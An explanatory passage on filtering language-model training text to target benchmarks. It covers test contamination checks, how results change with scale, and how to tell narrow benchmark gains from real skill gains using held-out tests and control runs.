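Roughly half of the improvement did not depend on targeting the tests used to measure it. With unfiltered text, the average on the ten tests was 63.3 percent. Filtering the text to target those tests raised the average by 3.2 points, and filtering it to target the other 39 raised it by 1.7.

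Leaked questions probably don't explain these results. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score on the ten tests by only 0.2 points, and even the best-matching documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples. But the researchers searched for shared sequences of words, which would miss reworded questions.

Small-scale tests can overstate how well narrowly chosen text will work for a large model. With a training budget of 10^20 operations, keeping only the best-matching 3 percent of the text gave the highest scores. At 10^23 operations, keeping about 30 percent would work best, according to the researchers' fitted curves.

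### Telling a broad gain from a narrow one

To find out what a batch of text taught a model, a developer can compare its gains on different sets of questions:

| What the model learned | Leaked or reworded questions | New questions from the same benchmark | Other benchmarks for the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular answers | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| How to do well on that benchmark | Gain | Gain | No gain |
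| The skill itself | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Spiesberger and colleagues found the pattern in the second row, which they call shallow generalization. Because of this pattern, holding back some of a benchmark's questions is not enough to rule out a narrow gain. The developer needs other tests of the same skill, preferably ones written after the training text was collected and not used to choose that text.

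Tests of other skills are also necessary, because training on a text can improve one real skill at the expense of others. When the Apple researchers chose text to target ARC-Easy, scores also rose on other tests of science and general knowledge, but text chosen for one kind of test often lowered scores on another. A developer who only needs a science tutor may accept lower scores on other kinds of test.

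A control run can help identify the cause of a benchmark gain. The developer trains a second model on the same amount of text about the same subjects, but without anything that closely matches a test question. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the matching questions, but if it remains, the text itself was useful. Both models should go through the intended fine-tuning before the final comparison, since fine-tuning may erase a gain seen in the base model.
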